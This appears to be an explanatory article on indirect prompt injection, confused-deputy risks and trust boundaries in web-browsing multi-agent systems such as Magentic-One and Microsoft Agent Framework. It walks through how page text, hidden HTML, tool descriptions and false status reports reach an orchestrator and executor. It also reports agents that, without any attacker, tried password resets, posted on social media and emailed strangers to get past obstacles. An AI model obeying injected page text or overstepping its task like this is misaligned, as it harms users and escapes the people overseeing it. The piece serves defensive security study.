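# Prompt injection and trust boundaries in multi-agent LLM systems that browse the web

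## Prompt injection, agents and trust boundaries

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). An attacker places instructions in text that the model processes, and the model follows them instead of, or alongside, the instructions of its developers or users. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in content, such as a web page, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the system.

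The damage a prompt injection can cause depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that only summarises pages can do little more than mislead its user. Many newer systems are multi-agent. An orchestrator plans the task and chooses which agent acts next, a browser agent opens and reads pages, and an executor runs code. The agent that reads a hostile page may have no dangerous powers, but the page's text can still cause harm if it reaches an agent that has them.

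### How an agent works

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only what is in its context window, the text it can take in at once. The same window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents.

By itself a model produces only text. Tools turn the text into action. The developer describes a set of functions in the context window, such as fetching a page or sending an email. The model writes out the name of a function and its arguments, ordinary software runs the function, and the result goes back into the context window. An agent is a model that does this repeatedly. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the architecture of web agents, give the usual loop in a few lines of code, which amount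 to this:

*aₜ* = *M*(*g*, *hₜ*, *oₜ*), and then *hₜ₊₁* = *hₜ* + (*oₜ*, *aₜ*)

At step *t*, the model *M* chooses an action *aₜ* based on the goal *g*, the history *hₜ* and the latest observation *oₜ*, which for a web agent is the current page. The software carries out the action, adds the observation and the action to the history, and repeats the process until the task is done. The model's input therefore includes the page's text when it chooses what to click, type or submit. Unless the software trims the history, a page the agent read at step 3 is still in the input at step 10.

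Web pages are awkward input to this loop because a single page can have many authors. Piet and colleagues point out that one product page may combine a seller's listing, customer reviews, advertisements and the platform's own recommendations, and pages also carry elements that no human visitor sees. An agent comparing reviews cannot skip what strangers wrote, because its task requires reading it.

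### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar problem that programmers met decades earlier in databases. A website may build a database query by joining a visitor's input to its own command in SQL, the usual query language. A visitor can then type something that the database executes as a command. In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, the software developer Willison (2025) dates the term to a post he wrote in September 2022, when others were already discussing the weakness. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if it exploits the joining of trusted and untrusted text.

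Prompt injection lacks the fix that works for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a parameterised query sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for input. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

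Developers use role tags to separate the parts of a chat model's input: system instructions, user messages, the model's own output and tool results, including web pages. The model should treat tool results as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally identify roles by these tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probe to text that read like a user's message but was tagged as tool output. If the tags determined which role the model perceived, the probe should have assigned "user" a probability near zero. In three of the models, it assigned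 a probability between 79% and 88%.

The same measure also tracked the success of real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. This second result is a correlation, but together with the first it is good evidence that models rely largely on how a text reads and much less on where it came from.

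It is unclear whether the condition is permanent. David C thinks prompt injection may never be as fully preventable as SQL injection. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model's architecture. Ordinary models give a word the same numerical representation (its embedding) whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so that the two differ from the first layer onward. The resulting models separated instructions from data better, even without safety training, but they still don't guarantee that separation as a database does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around a separation that relies on the model.

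### Injections, jailbreaks and plain falsehoods

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In Willison's harmless example, the user of a translation application enters a request instead of text to translate, and gets back a poem about a pirate. Research before 2023 largely assumed that attacks came from a malicious user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone other than the user does the prompting. If an application retrieves outside material, an attacker can leave instructions where the application is likely to find them. The paper demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Text on a page that was invisible to human visitors still affected the model when it read the page from the browser's sidebar.

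David C gives a more everyday example. A recruiter's system scores CVs against a job description, and one candidate hides a request for approval in his CV. The candidate has no access to the system, but the hidden text can determine his score.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safety training to get something its developer wants it to refuse, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. A filter trained to detect jailbreaks looks for harmful requests, but Willison notes that it would find nothing to flag in an email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. That request would be legitimate if it came from the user. The categories overlap in some cases. An injection can override safety rules that an application keeps in its prompt, and Ye and colleagues count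 jailbreaks that impersonate a more privileged speaker as prompt injection.

Web pages also contain false claims, and a system can go wrong by believing them. Piet and colleagues exclude such cases. In their example, a user wants the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200. A review of a $2,000 pair containing an instruction to the model to ignore the budget is an attack on the agent, but fake praise for the second-best pair in the price range is not, because it could also fool a human shopper. This test is useful, but it doesn't clearly classify a false statement of fact that only a machine would treat as a reason to act.

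### The confused deputy

In computer security, the confused deputy problem occurs when a component with privileges uses them for someone who lacks them. Suppose an office assistant may pay bills from the firm's account, and a stranger drops an invoice into the in-tray that looks like all the others. If the assistant pays it, the assistant has used their access to the account on behalf of someone who has none.

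The term comes from a late-1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, had permission to write files in its system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

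Every part had worked as designed. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters", because it held some authority from the user and some from its own installation, and could not specify which it was using for each file. He also shows that checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, while banning the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have had no capability for the billing file, and so could not have directed the compiler to write to it.

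A web agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It often acts with the user's logged-in accounts and takes directions from a context window that strangers contribute to. David C accepts the parallel but sees an important difference. The engineers at Tymshare could change the compiler to declare whose authority it was using, but a language model is, in his phrase, an "inherently confusable deputy", with no dependable way of tying each output to the party that prompted it. If he is right, it makes sense to limit what the deputy can do and to put those limits in ordinary software.

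### Trust boundaries and the same-origin policy

A trust boundary is a point where information or authority passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. In the office example, a boundary lies between the in-tray and the cheque book, and the assistant failed to check anything there. A multi-agent system has boundaries between the page and the browser agent, between the browser agent and the orchestrator, and between the orchestrator and the executor.

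Ordinary web browsers are an example of a working trust boundary. They run code from strangers, often with the user's bank open in the next tab, and the same-origin policy keeps the two apart. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin by its scheme (such as https), host name and port. Scripts from one origin can freely use what belongs to that origin, but in general they cannot read information from another. They are mostly allowed to send information to other origins, because otherwise a page could not even link to another site. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

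The policy has gaps. Barth mentions universities where every student's pages share an origin, so the browser does not isolate one student's pages from another's. A site that carelessly includes visitors' text in its pages may also give that text the site's full authority, a flaw known as cross-site scripting. But a browser can at least display some content, such as images, without giving it any power to act.

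Almost any content a model takes in can affect its behavior. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, found that a single static image was enough to deliver an attack on a multi-agent system. They contrast the sophisticated isolation in browsers with the blurry line between trusted and untrusted content in multi-agent systems. The same-origin policy restricts a page's scripts, but it was not designed to restrict an agent that reads a page on one site and then acts on another with the user's own permissions. Researchers have since tested this gap in AI browsers.

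### The attacker's means and aims

A threat model sets out who the attacker is and what he can do. In the threat model for systems that browse the web, an honest user asks for something ordinary, and nobody has tampered with the agents' models, code or standing instructions. The attacker controls only some of the content that the system may read. He cannot prompt the system directly or see inside the model.

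Published threat models differ slightly in how much content the attacker controls. Piet and colleagues trust website owners and focus on third parties such as reviewers, advertisers and forum users. Triedman and colleagues allow for wholly malicious websites and, in a stronger variant, hostile files already on the user's device. It seems safer to assume that site owners may be hostile when a system follows links to arbitrary websites. An honest agent may still be unreliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and calls for security that holds however the model behaves.

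Such an attacker may want the system to take actions the user did not request, or to distort the result of the task the user did request. The first aim involves the system's control flow, meaning which agents and tools it calls, in what order and under what conditions. In control-flow hijacking, untrusted content changes which agents or tools the system calls, as when an agent that sets out to read reviews ends up wiring money. Piet and colleagues call the second aim outcome manipulation. For example, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a seller's planted text gets the agent to buy a copy from a lesser brand.

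Piet and colleagues compare hijacking to running an attacker's code inside a program, and outcome manipulation to corrupting a value the program uses. Outcome manipulation works through data flow, the movement of values such as page text into later calls and messages. A defence can stop one of these attacks without stopping the other. For example, if the software fixes the list of permitted steps before the agent opens any page, a page can't add a bank transfer, but it may still lead the agent to buy the wrong watch.

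Triedman and colleagues distinguish the hijacking of a multi-agent system from indirect prompt injection, a term they reserve for planted instructions that work on a single agent's reasoning. Greshake and colleagues had earlier used the term more broadly, to include control over whether and how an application calls other services. In that broader sense, hijacking is one possible result of indirect prompt injection.

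### Attack success rate and utility

Experiments in this field mainly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment with simulated banking, office, travel and Slack tasks, measures utility with and without attacks. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal, in which the agent solves the user's task without any side effect of the attack.

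Attack success rate and utility mean little separately, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Real defences make less extreme versions of that trade-off. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, measured an average utility of 74% without any defence, and a simple direct attack succeeded 56% of the time. SecAlign++ lowered attack success but also reduced utility to 58%. PromptArmor kept utility at 74% but gave no protection against the direct attack, which still succeeded 56% of the time. DataFilter reduced utility to 63%, and attack success was still 51%.

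How much a defence reduces a system's utility also depends on the system's tasks. PIGuard, a filter meant to detect injections, reduced utility by only two points in PIArena's tests. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which builds on AgentDojo's tasks, the same filter reduced the utility of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro from 89.5% to 54.4%. For detectors like PIGuard, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) recommends measuring the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. For other defences, it recommends scoring answers against known correct ones, because comparing them with an undefended model's answers does not adequately show how well the defended model does its work.

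An agent can have a low attack success rate because it often fails to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions. In the logs, however, the model often put off financial actions when the request left details open, so at least part of its perfect score came from not acting. To reduce this inaction before measuring, the experimenters then told the model that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification.

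An attack's success rate depends on the attack as well as the system. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard in place, AgentDojo's static attack, whose text does not adapt to its target, succeeded 0.0% of the time, while AutoDojo's generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. The rate also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. On the banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the request specified everything.

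## How an orchestrator delegates work to browser and executor agents

How far text from a hostile page can spread depends on how a system passes work between agents. Magentic-One, an open-source system from Microsoft Research, is a good example because Microsoft published its design in detail and carried it over into its current framework. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an orchestrator that directs four other agents. WebSurfer, the browser agent, operates a web browser, FileSurfer reads local files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, the executor, runs them.

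### Magentic-One's two loops

The orchestrator works in two loops. The outer loop plans the task, and the inner loop carries it out one step at a time.

When a request arrives, the orchestrator first fills in a task ledger, which serves as its short-term memory. The ledger lists known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Labelling the guesses lets the model use information from its training without treating it as established. The orchestrator then reads a description of each agent and writes a step-by-step plan in ordinary language, assigning each step to an agent. Fourney and colleagues treat this plan as a hint. Nothing enforces it, and both the orchestrator and the other agents may depart from it.

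In each round of the inner loop, the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

- Has the team fully met the request?
- Is it going round in circles?
- Is it getting anywhere?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should the orchestrator tell or ask that agent?

The orchestrator's model bases its answers on the task ledger and the conversation so far. Ordinary software then reads the answers and passes the instruction to the chosen agent. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* documents this step for AutoGen, the framework Magentic-One runs on. The software raises an error if an answer is missing or the next agent is not a valid choice, but only the model assesses whether the choice is sensible.

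A counter goes up by one whenever the orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress. In the published experiments, the orchestrator continued while the counter was two or below. Above two, it left the inner loop and reviewed what might have gone wrong, what information it had gathered and what to try next. It then updated the task ledger, revised the plan and started a new round of steps. All the agents clear their contexts after a change of plan, so information from a page survives only if the orchestrator recorded it in the ledger. AutoGen's version allows three stalls by default and stops after 20 turns.

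The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. The orchestrator then reviews the full transcript and the ledger, and gives the user an answer or its best guess.

### The four worker agents

Fourney and colleagues compare the orchestrator's work with WebSurfer, the browser agent, to telephone technical support. The orchestrator decides what to do but cannot operate the page itself, so it relies on WebSurfer to carry out its instructions and describe the result. WebSurfer turns each request into a single action, such as visiting an address, clicking a button or typing in a box, and replies with a screenshot and a written description of the page. To find the right button, it uses a screenshot with the page's elements marked and text describing what is outside the visible area.

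WebSurfer can also summarise a whole document or answer a question about it in one step, so the orchestrator doesn't have to send repeated instructions to scroll down. The orchestrator then works from WebSurfer's account of text it has not processed itself.

FileSurfer does much the same for local files. It can list folders and open PDFs, Office documents, images and recordings, but its preview application is read-only. Coder is a language model with instructions for writing code and analysing the other agents' findings. It writes a new standalone program for each request, and when a program fails, it reads the console output and writes a complete replacement.

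ComputerTerminal runs the Python code or shell commands it receives, including commands that install new software. It contains no language model, so it has no safety training that might lead it to refuse. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.teams.magentic_one*, it runs code without asking for approval unless the developer supplies an approval function. If the developer has not chosen where code should run, the software uses a Docker container, which isolates programs from the rest of the machine. If Docker is unavailable, the software prints a warning and runs the code directly on the user's computer.

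Other multi-agent systems often divide work by role, such as planner, researcher and critic. Fourney and colleagues divided it by tool, mainly to make agents easier to reuse, but also because two agents with different roles may both need a browser or a way to run code. Dividing work this way also puts the browser and the shell in different agents.

That separation is weaker than it looks because the agents share a conversation. Microsoft's documentation describes group chat, a pattern for coordinating agents, as a star with the orchestrator at the centre. After each agent's turn, the orchestrator broadcasts the reply to all the others, so every agent has the full history before it acts. Microsoft's "magentic" pattern, the current version of Magentic-One, has the same architecture. The table below assumes this arrangement.

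| Agent | What it reads | Whom it can message | Tools | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request, both ledgers and every agent's replies | All the agents, and the user | None beyond choosing and instructing agents | Nothing directly, but it can misdirect any other agent |
| WebSurfer (browser agent) | Web pages, its instructions and the shared conversation | The orchestrator, which broadcasts the reply | A browser in which it can navigate, click, type and read | Accounts the user has logged in to, and anything a web form can change |
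| FileSurfer | Local files, its instructions and the shared conversation | The orchestrator, which broadcasts the reply | A read-only file viewer | No files, but it can copy private text into the conversation |
| Coder | Its instructions and the shared conversation, including console output | The orchestrator, which broadcasts the reply | None; it writes code as text | Nothing until something runs its code |
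| ComputerTerminal (executor) | Code and commands in the messages it receives | The orchestrator, which broadcasts the output | Python and a command shell | Files, software and data within reach of the machine or container |

### A laptop comparison, message by message

Suppose a user wants to compare the price and warranty of a laptop at three online shops, calculate the cost per year of warranty, and save the results as a table. The list below shows how a system with Magentic-One's design might do this. It condenses the work at each shop, which would take several exchanges in practice because WebSurfer performs one action at a time.

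1. The user sends the request to the orchestrator with the addresses of the three shops.
2. The orchestrator fills in the task ledger. It already has the addresses, it needs to look up the prices and warranties, and it needs to calculate the yearly costs. Its plan assigns the browsing to WebSurfer, the script to Coder and the running of the script to ComputerTerminal.
3. The orchestrator asks WebSurfer for the price and warranty at the first shop.
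4. WebSurfer replies that the laptop costs $900 and has a two-year warranty. The orchestrator broadcasts the reply, as it does with every later one.
5. The orchestrator asks WebSurfer about the second shop.
6. WebSurfer replies that the price is $1,050. It adds that the page shows no warranty but has a tab for full specifications.
7. The orchestrator asks WebSurfer to open the tab, a step that was not in its plan.
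8. WebSurfer replies that the warranty lasts three years.
9. The orchestrator asks about the third shop, and WebSurfer replies that the laptop costs $840 there with a one-year warranty.
10. The orchestrator asks Coder for a script that divides each price by the years of warranty and saves a table.
11. Coder replies with a program that contains the three prices and three warranty periods.
12. The orchestrator chooses ComputerTerminal, which runs the program and returns an error because a software library is missing.
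13. The orchestrator records a lack of progress, which raises the stall counter to one, and asks Coder for a version that works without the library.
14. Coder replies with a new program.
15. ComputerTerminal runs it and returns a message that the program has saved the table.
16. The orchestrator judges the request complete. It tells the user where the table is and that the yearly costs are $450, $350 and $840, so the laptop with the highest price is the cheapest per year of warranty.

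Only WebSurfer opened the shops' pages, and no other agent compared the prices in its replies with those pages. Coder put the prices into its program, and ComputerTerminal wrote them to a file.

### Results and status reports

The text in this run included what Triedman and colleagues call data and metadata. Data is the content that agents produce, here the information the user wanted, such as the $1,050 price that ended up in the table. Metadata describes how the work is going and includes status reports, error messages and progress updates. The report that the second shop's page showed no warranty and the error message about the library were both metadata, and both changed what the orchestrator did next.

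Agents send results and status reports to the orchestrator through the same channel. WebSurfer's reply about the second shop contained both in ordinary text, and both came from its reading of the shop's page. The orchestrator could see only a screenshot of the page, so it had little choice but to believe both. Error messages from code are somewhat more trustworthy because Python generates them, but a program's output can also contain any text the program has read. Triedman and colleagues based their attacks on false status reports.

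Trusting a report too readily causes problems even without an attacker. When Fourney and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in Magentic-One's logs, the second most common was that agents marked work as complete without checking it properly. The most common was that agents kept repeating actions that weren't working, such as the same unsuccessful search. This ranking is rough because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the sorting.

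A system that ignored status reports would do worse, though. In the laptop task, it would have had no warranty information for the second shop and no working script. Nobody can write a complete plan for a website they have not seen, and much of the reason for having an orchestrator is that it can change the plan along the way.

Fourney and colleagues measured the value of Magentic-One's orchestrator by replacing it with one that only chose which agent acted next. On the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general AI assistants, performance fell by 31%. The simpler orchestrator lacked ledgers, a plan, loop detection and explicit instructions to other agents, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of replanning. The result is also old. The best version of Magentic-One, using 2024 models, answered 38% of GAIA's test questions, compared with 92% for people.

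The logs contain examples of how the agents adapted. When the experimenters removed Coder and ComputerTerminal from the team, the remaining agents solved a coding task by having FileSurfer read the code and predict its output. When they removed FileSurfer, the agents looked for an online viewer that could open a PDF.

The same resourcefulness can do harm. A configuration error once prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. In other runs, agents tried to get help from people by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors, and one drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because human observers stopped them. The agents did all this without any prompting from an attacker. They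 had met an obstacle and looked for a way around it, as the orchestrator is supposed to make them do.

Replanning also takes time and money. Most tasks took dozens of model calls, and a single task could take tens of minutes and cost several dollars. Fourney and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, in which the orchestrator writes its plan as a program and must follow it. They leave open which kind of control flow suits which tasks.

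### Other ways of choosing the next agent

Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph, *MAS* = (*A*, *C*), where *A* is the set of agents and *C* the set of connections between them. Frameworks differ in which connections they allow and how they choose the next one to follow.

In AutoGen's Round Robin, the simplest case, agents take turns in a fixed order and each broadcasts its message to the rest. If the order were WebSurfer, Coder, ComputerTerminal, Coder would get its turn after WebSurfer had taken just one action at the first shop. This wastes turns, but it prevents text on a web page from changing which agent goes next, although the text can still change what an agent does on its turn.

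According to Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, AutoGen's Selector uses a model to pick an agent based on the conversation and each agent's name and description. The Selector keeps no ledger and writes no instruction for the agent it picks, so a developer who wants a plan has to add an agent to make one.

In Microsoft's example, a planning agent splits a question about a basketball player into four subtasks. A search agent finds his rebound totals for two seasons, and an analyst agent calculates that the total rose by about 86%. The search results appear word for word in the shared conversation because AutoGen's standard agent returns a tool's output as its reply by default. If the tool fetched web pages, every agent on the team would receive their text unsummarized.

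A developer can limit the model's choice of which agent goes next. In Microsoft's second version of the example, a short function returns control to the planning agent after every message from another agent, so the model chooses only which agent follows the planner.

Two of AutoGen's other team types have no central orchestrator making decisions. In Swarm, the active agent hands over to the next one by sending a handoff message. In GraphFlow, an experimental feature, the developer defines the permitted routes between agents in advance. A route can depend on whether the last message contains a particular string, so text from a web page might affect which route the system takes, but it could not create a new one.

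An agent can also serve as a tool for another agent. Microsoft's guide to migrating from AutoGen to its successor, Agent Framework, explains how to build this. The developer wraps a specialist agent in a function and gives the function to a coordinator. In Agent Framework, the function has a name, a description and a text argument for the request. When the coordinator calls the function, the specialist receives the request much as it would receive one from a user, and its answer returns to the coordinator as a tool result.

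For the laptop task, a coordinator could call a browser agent once for each shop, then pass only the three prices and three warranty periods to a coding agent, which would not see the rest of the browser agent's output. An agent in Agent Framework keeps no history between calls unless the developer gives it a session, whereas AutoGen's standard agent keeps the history of earlier calls.

This connection is much narrower than a shared conversation. But the parent is in effect the child agent's user, so the child has no obvious way to tell whether a request reflects what the real user wanted or something the parent read on a page.

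Triedman and colleagues also tested two frameworks from outside Microsoft, CrewAI and MetaGPT, which they chose because both could browse the web, read documents and run code with little setup. They ran CrewAI with its default orchestrator, which could adapt much as Magentic-One's does. In one run, it opened a harmless dummy file it had created, detected that this was not what the user had asked for, and went back to the original file, which was the attacker's.

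### From AutoGen to Agent Framework

AutoGen appears often in the security research, but Microsoft no longer recommends it for new projects. In October 2025, the company introduced Agent Framework to combine AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its other toolkit for building agents. VentureBeat quoted Microsoft at the time as saying it was putting both older products into maintenance mode, with bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features. AutoGen's introductory page now describes it as community-managed and directs anyone starting a new project to Agent Framework.

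Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework in April 2026, promising stable interfaces and long-term support. In July, Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced that five ways of coordinating agents were now stable in both Python and .NET: sequential, concurrent, group chat, handoff and magentic.

Agent Framework's magentic pattern keeps most of Magentic-One's control flow. A manager agent plans the task, fills in a progress ledger each round, counts stalls and replans. The standard manager uses fixed prompts from the original paper. Research on how false status reports mislead Magentic-One's orchestrator is therefore still relevant to Agent Framework, although success rates from AutoGen may not carry over to other models and teams.

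The worker agents have changed more. Agent Framework lets developers define their own specialists for the magentic pattern, though Microsoft cautions that nobody has tested how well the pattern performs outside the original Magentic-One design. The example team in its documentation consists of a researcher without a browser and a coder that runs its programs in a hosted code interpreter instead of a shell on the user's machine. To run the laptop task described above, a developer would have to add a browser agent and decide which accounts it could use.

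## Where web content enters the agents' loops

In the laptop task, the other agents knew the shops' pages only through WebSurfer's replies, which can contain far more than an answer to the orchestrator's question. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer*, the AutoGen documentation for this browser agent, says that after an action WebSurfer returns a screenshot, the page's metadata, a description of the action, and the page's inner text, which is roughly what a visitor would get by copying the whole page. The documentation also warns that WebSurfer may be susceptible to prompt injection from web pages.

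### Entry points

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says injections can appear in malicious sites, user reviews and iframes (windows in a page that display content from elsewhere). The table lists the technical routes web content takes to reach an agent, using Magentic-One's agents as the example.

| Entry point | What it contains | Which agent reads it |
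|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Listings, reviews, advertisements and anything else on display | WebSurfer, and every agent that receives its reply |
| Hidden HTML and metadata | Comments in the page's code, undisplayed elements, and descriptions meant for search engines | Every agent that receives WebSurfer's reply, if the reply includes them |
| HTTP headers | Lines that a server sends ahead of the page | No agent through WebSurfer, but a program that downloads the page could print them |
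| Accessibility tree | Roles and names of buttons, links and fields, meant for screen readers | WebSurfer, which uses the names to choose what to click |
| Screenshots | Everything in view, including text inside pictures | WebSurfer and the orchestrator |
| Search results | Titles and excerpts from the sites listed | WebSurfer, before it has visited those sites |
| Downloaded files | Documents, images, recordings and data | FileSurfer |
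| Error pages | A site's own page for a missing address, or an error message from the browser software | WebSurfer reads the site's page, and the orchestrator receives software errors as WebSurfer's reply |
| WebMCP tool descriptions | Names and descriptions of functions that a site offers to agents | A browser agent that supports WebMCP, which is newer than WebSurfer |

WebSurfer's model chooses a click before the next page has loaded. Ordinary software then performs the click, waits for the new page and assembles the reply to the orchestrator. In an early version of the agent, published as Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer._multimodal_web_surfer*, that reply included the page's metadata and any text the software recognised in the screenshot, so the orchestrator could receive text from a page before WebSurfer's model had decided whether any of it was relevant.

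The early code also gave WebSurfer's model the accessible names of a page's controls, including those outside the visible area. When the agent clicked a control, the software put its name into a first-person sentence reporting the click, so a few words written by the site became part of the agent's own account of its actions.

Downloads lose their connection with a website more completely. If the developer has set a download folder, the early code saves the file there and then opens a generated page that gives the file's name and location on disk. The report links to that page instead of the site. FileSurfer can later open the file like any other local document. It converts documents to Markdown, a simple text format, and Fourney and colleagues note that it therefore can't answer questions about their layout or visual style. A person might notice that a paragraph at the foot of a CV was in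 tiny grey type, but FileSurfer could not detect this.

### Tools that a website describes

The Web Model Context Protocol, or WebMCP, lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. A laptop shop might supply a function that returns a product's price and warranty, saving the agent several clicks. Google (2026) is testing WebMCP in Chrome through an origin trial, which lets sites sign up to use an unfinished feature, and warns that the protocol may change.

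An agent's developer normally writes its tool descriptions, but with WebMCP the model reads descriptions written by the site. In its June 2026 guidance for agent developers, Google warns that a site could hide instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters.

The guidance also covers trustworthy sites whose tools return other people's text, such as user comments. Piet and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a function to fetch product reviews. The function works as documented, but an instruction in one of the reviews could lead the agent to call another function and add something to the user's cart.

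A malicious tool on a site may come from a third party rather than the site's owner. Pages commonly load other companies' scripts for advertising or analytics, and under the same-origin policy these scripts run with the authority of the page that includes them. Yu and Yeh (2026) identify an attack in which a third-party script adds a malicious tool during an active session.

WebMCP lets sites mark where text came from. In its guidance for websites, updated in September 2026, Google suggests adding a label called `untrustedContentHint` to any tool that returns users' text or data from outside. An honest shop could label a tool that returns reviews, but a hostile shop has no reason to. The label also does nothing unless the agent's developer has told the model, or the software around it, how to treat marked text. And because it applies to the whole tool, an agent would have to treat both prices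 and reviews as untrusted if one tool returned them together.

### One customer review, from page to program

Suppose a customer of the second shop in the laptop task writes a review complaining that the third year of warranty is worthless, because the manufacturer rejects most claims by then. The review contains no instruction and may be sincere. On the shop's page, it appears in the reviews section below the customer's name and a star rating, so any shopper can see that it is one person's opinion.

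WebSurfer's model receives a screenshot of the page. If the name, the stars and the heading are all visible, they still identify the text as a review. But the early code puts both the screenshot and the orchestrator's instructions in "user" messages, so the message type doesn't distinguish the page from a request.

What the other agents receive depends on whether WebSurfer acts or answers. If it scrolls down to the review, the software's report includes the page's title and address, so the other agents can identify the shop but may not be able to distinguish its text from the customer's. If WebSurfer answers the orchestrator's question directly, the software sends only the words the model wrote. The code doesn't require those words to identify the source. The model might write that, according to one reviewer, the third year of the warranty is worthless, or it might report two years of useful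 warranty without mentioning the review.

The reply enters the shared transcript under WebSurfer's name because the software labels a message by the agent that sent it, not by the page or person whose words it contains. *AgentX* (2025), which compares ways of organising agents, similarly reports that in its runs of Magentic-One, agents pass on their reflections on a tool's output rather than their entire context, so the next agent cannot look back at the original.

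An address in the transcript helps only if a model uses it. Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One on a Postmill forum containing data copied from Reddit. WebSurfer only occasionally identified that it was not on Reddit, which the researchers took as a sign that websites could fool it.

The orchestrator then tells Coder, in its progress ledger, to use two years as the second shop's warranty. Because the instruction comes from the agent that directs all the others, Coder cannot tell that the figure began as a customer's complaint. Coder writes a program that includes the number 2 but not its source. ComputerTerminal runs the program, which divides $1,050 by two and gives a yearly cost of $525 instead of $350. The first shop, at $450 a year, now appears cheapest.

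The claim could also enter the task ledger if the run stalled and the orchestrator revised its plan. The ledger's headings show how confident the orchestrator is in an item, but not who supplied it, and a mistaken orchestrator could list the customer's opinion as a verified fact. The entry would survive the change of plan, but any report that gave the shop's address would be lost. Every agent may then work from the entry. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes the ledger as a collective memory accessible to all agents, and *AgentX* reports that they all receive the orchestrator's fact sheet and plan.

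A person checking the work might not notice either. Agent Framework's magentic pattern has an optional review step. In that step, Microsoft's sample code displays the proposed plan and, if there is one, the progress ledger, both written by the orchestrator.

### Why summaries and memory lose the source

When the request is only for a price and a warranty period, a model writing a summary can easily drop the source of a statement. It also rewrites what it keeps. Ye and colleagues found that models infer a passage's role largely from how it reads, and after WebSurfer has paraphrased the review, it reads like a colleague's report rather than a customer's complaint.

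Memory adds to the problem because it often stores text without its original context. WebSurfer's early code removes old screenshots from the history it gives its model but keeps the text from the same messages. A later call to the model may therefore include the review's wording without the stars and customer's name shown in the screenshot. AgentFold, another web agent, condenses its history for longer tasks. It still chooses actions from the summarised history and the latest page, so in Piet and colleagues' view an injection can still affect its decisions.

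Magentic-One discards what it has learned when a task ends. Fourney and colleagues considered this a limitation because its agents had to keep rediscovering how to use the same site, and they called long-term memory a key direction for research. But a system with such a memory could carry a mistaken or malicious statement from a web page into tasks that never involved that page.

Summarising can also help. If WebSurfer replies with only a price and a number of years, no instruction from the page reaches the other agents. This depends, however, on the model ignoring the instruction when it writes the summary. A developer could ask WebSurfer to name its sources, but the model that read the untrusted page would still decide what to write. Fourney and colleagues did not measure how often Magentic-One's reports include their sources, so it is hard to judge how often sources are lost in practice.

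### Injections on the public web

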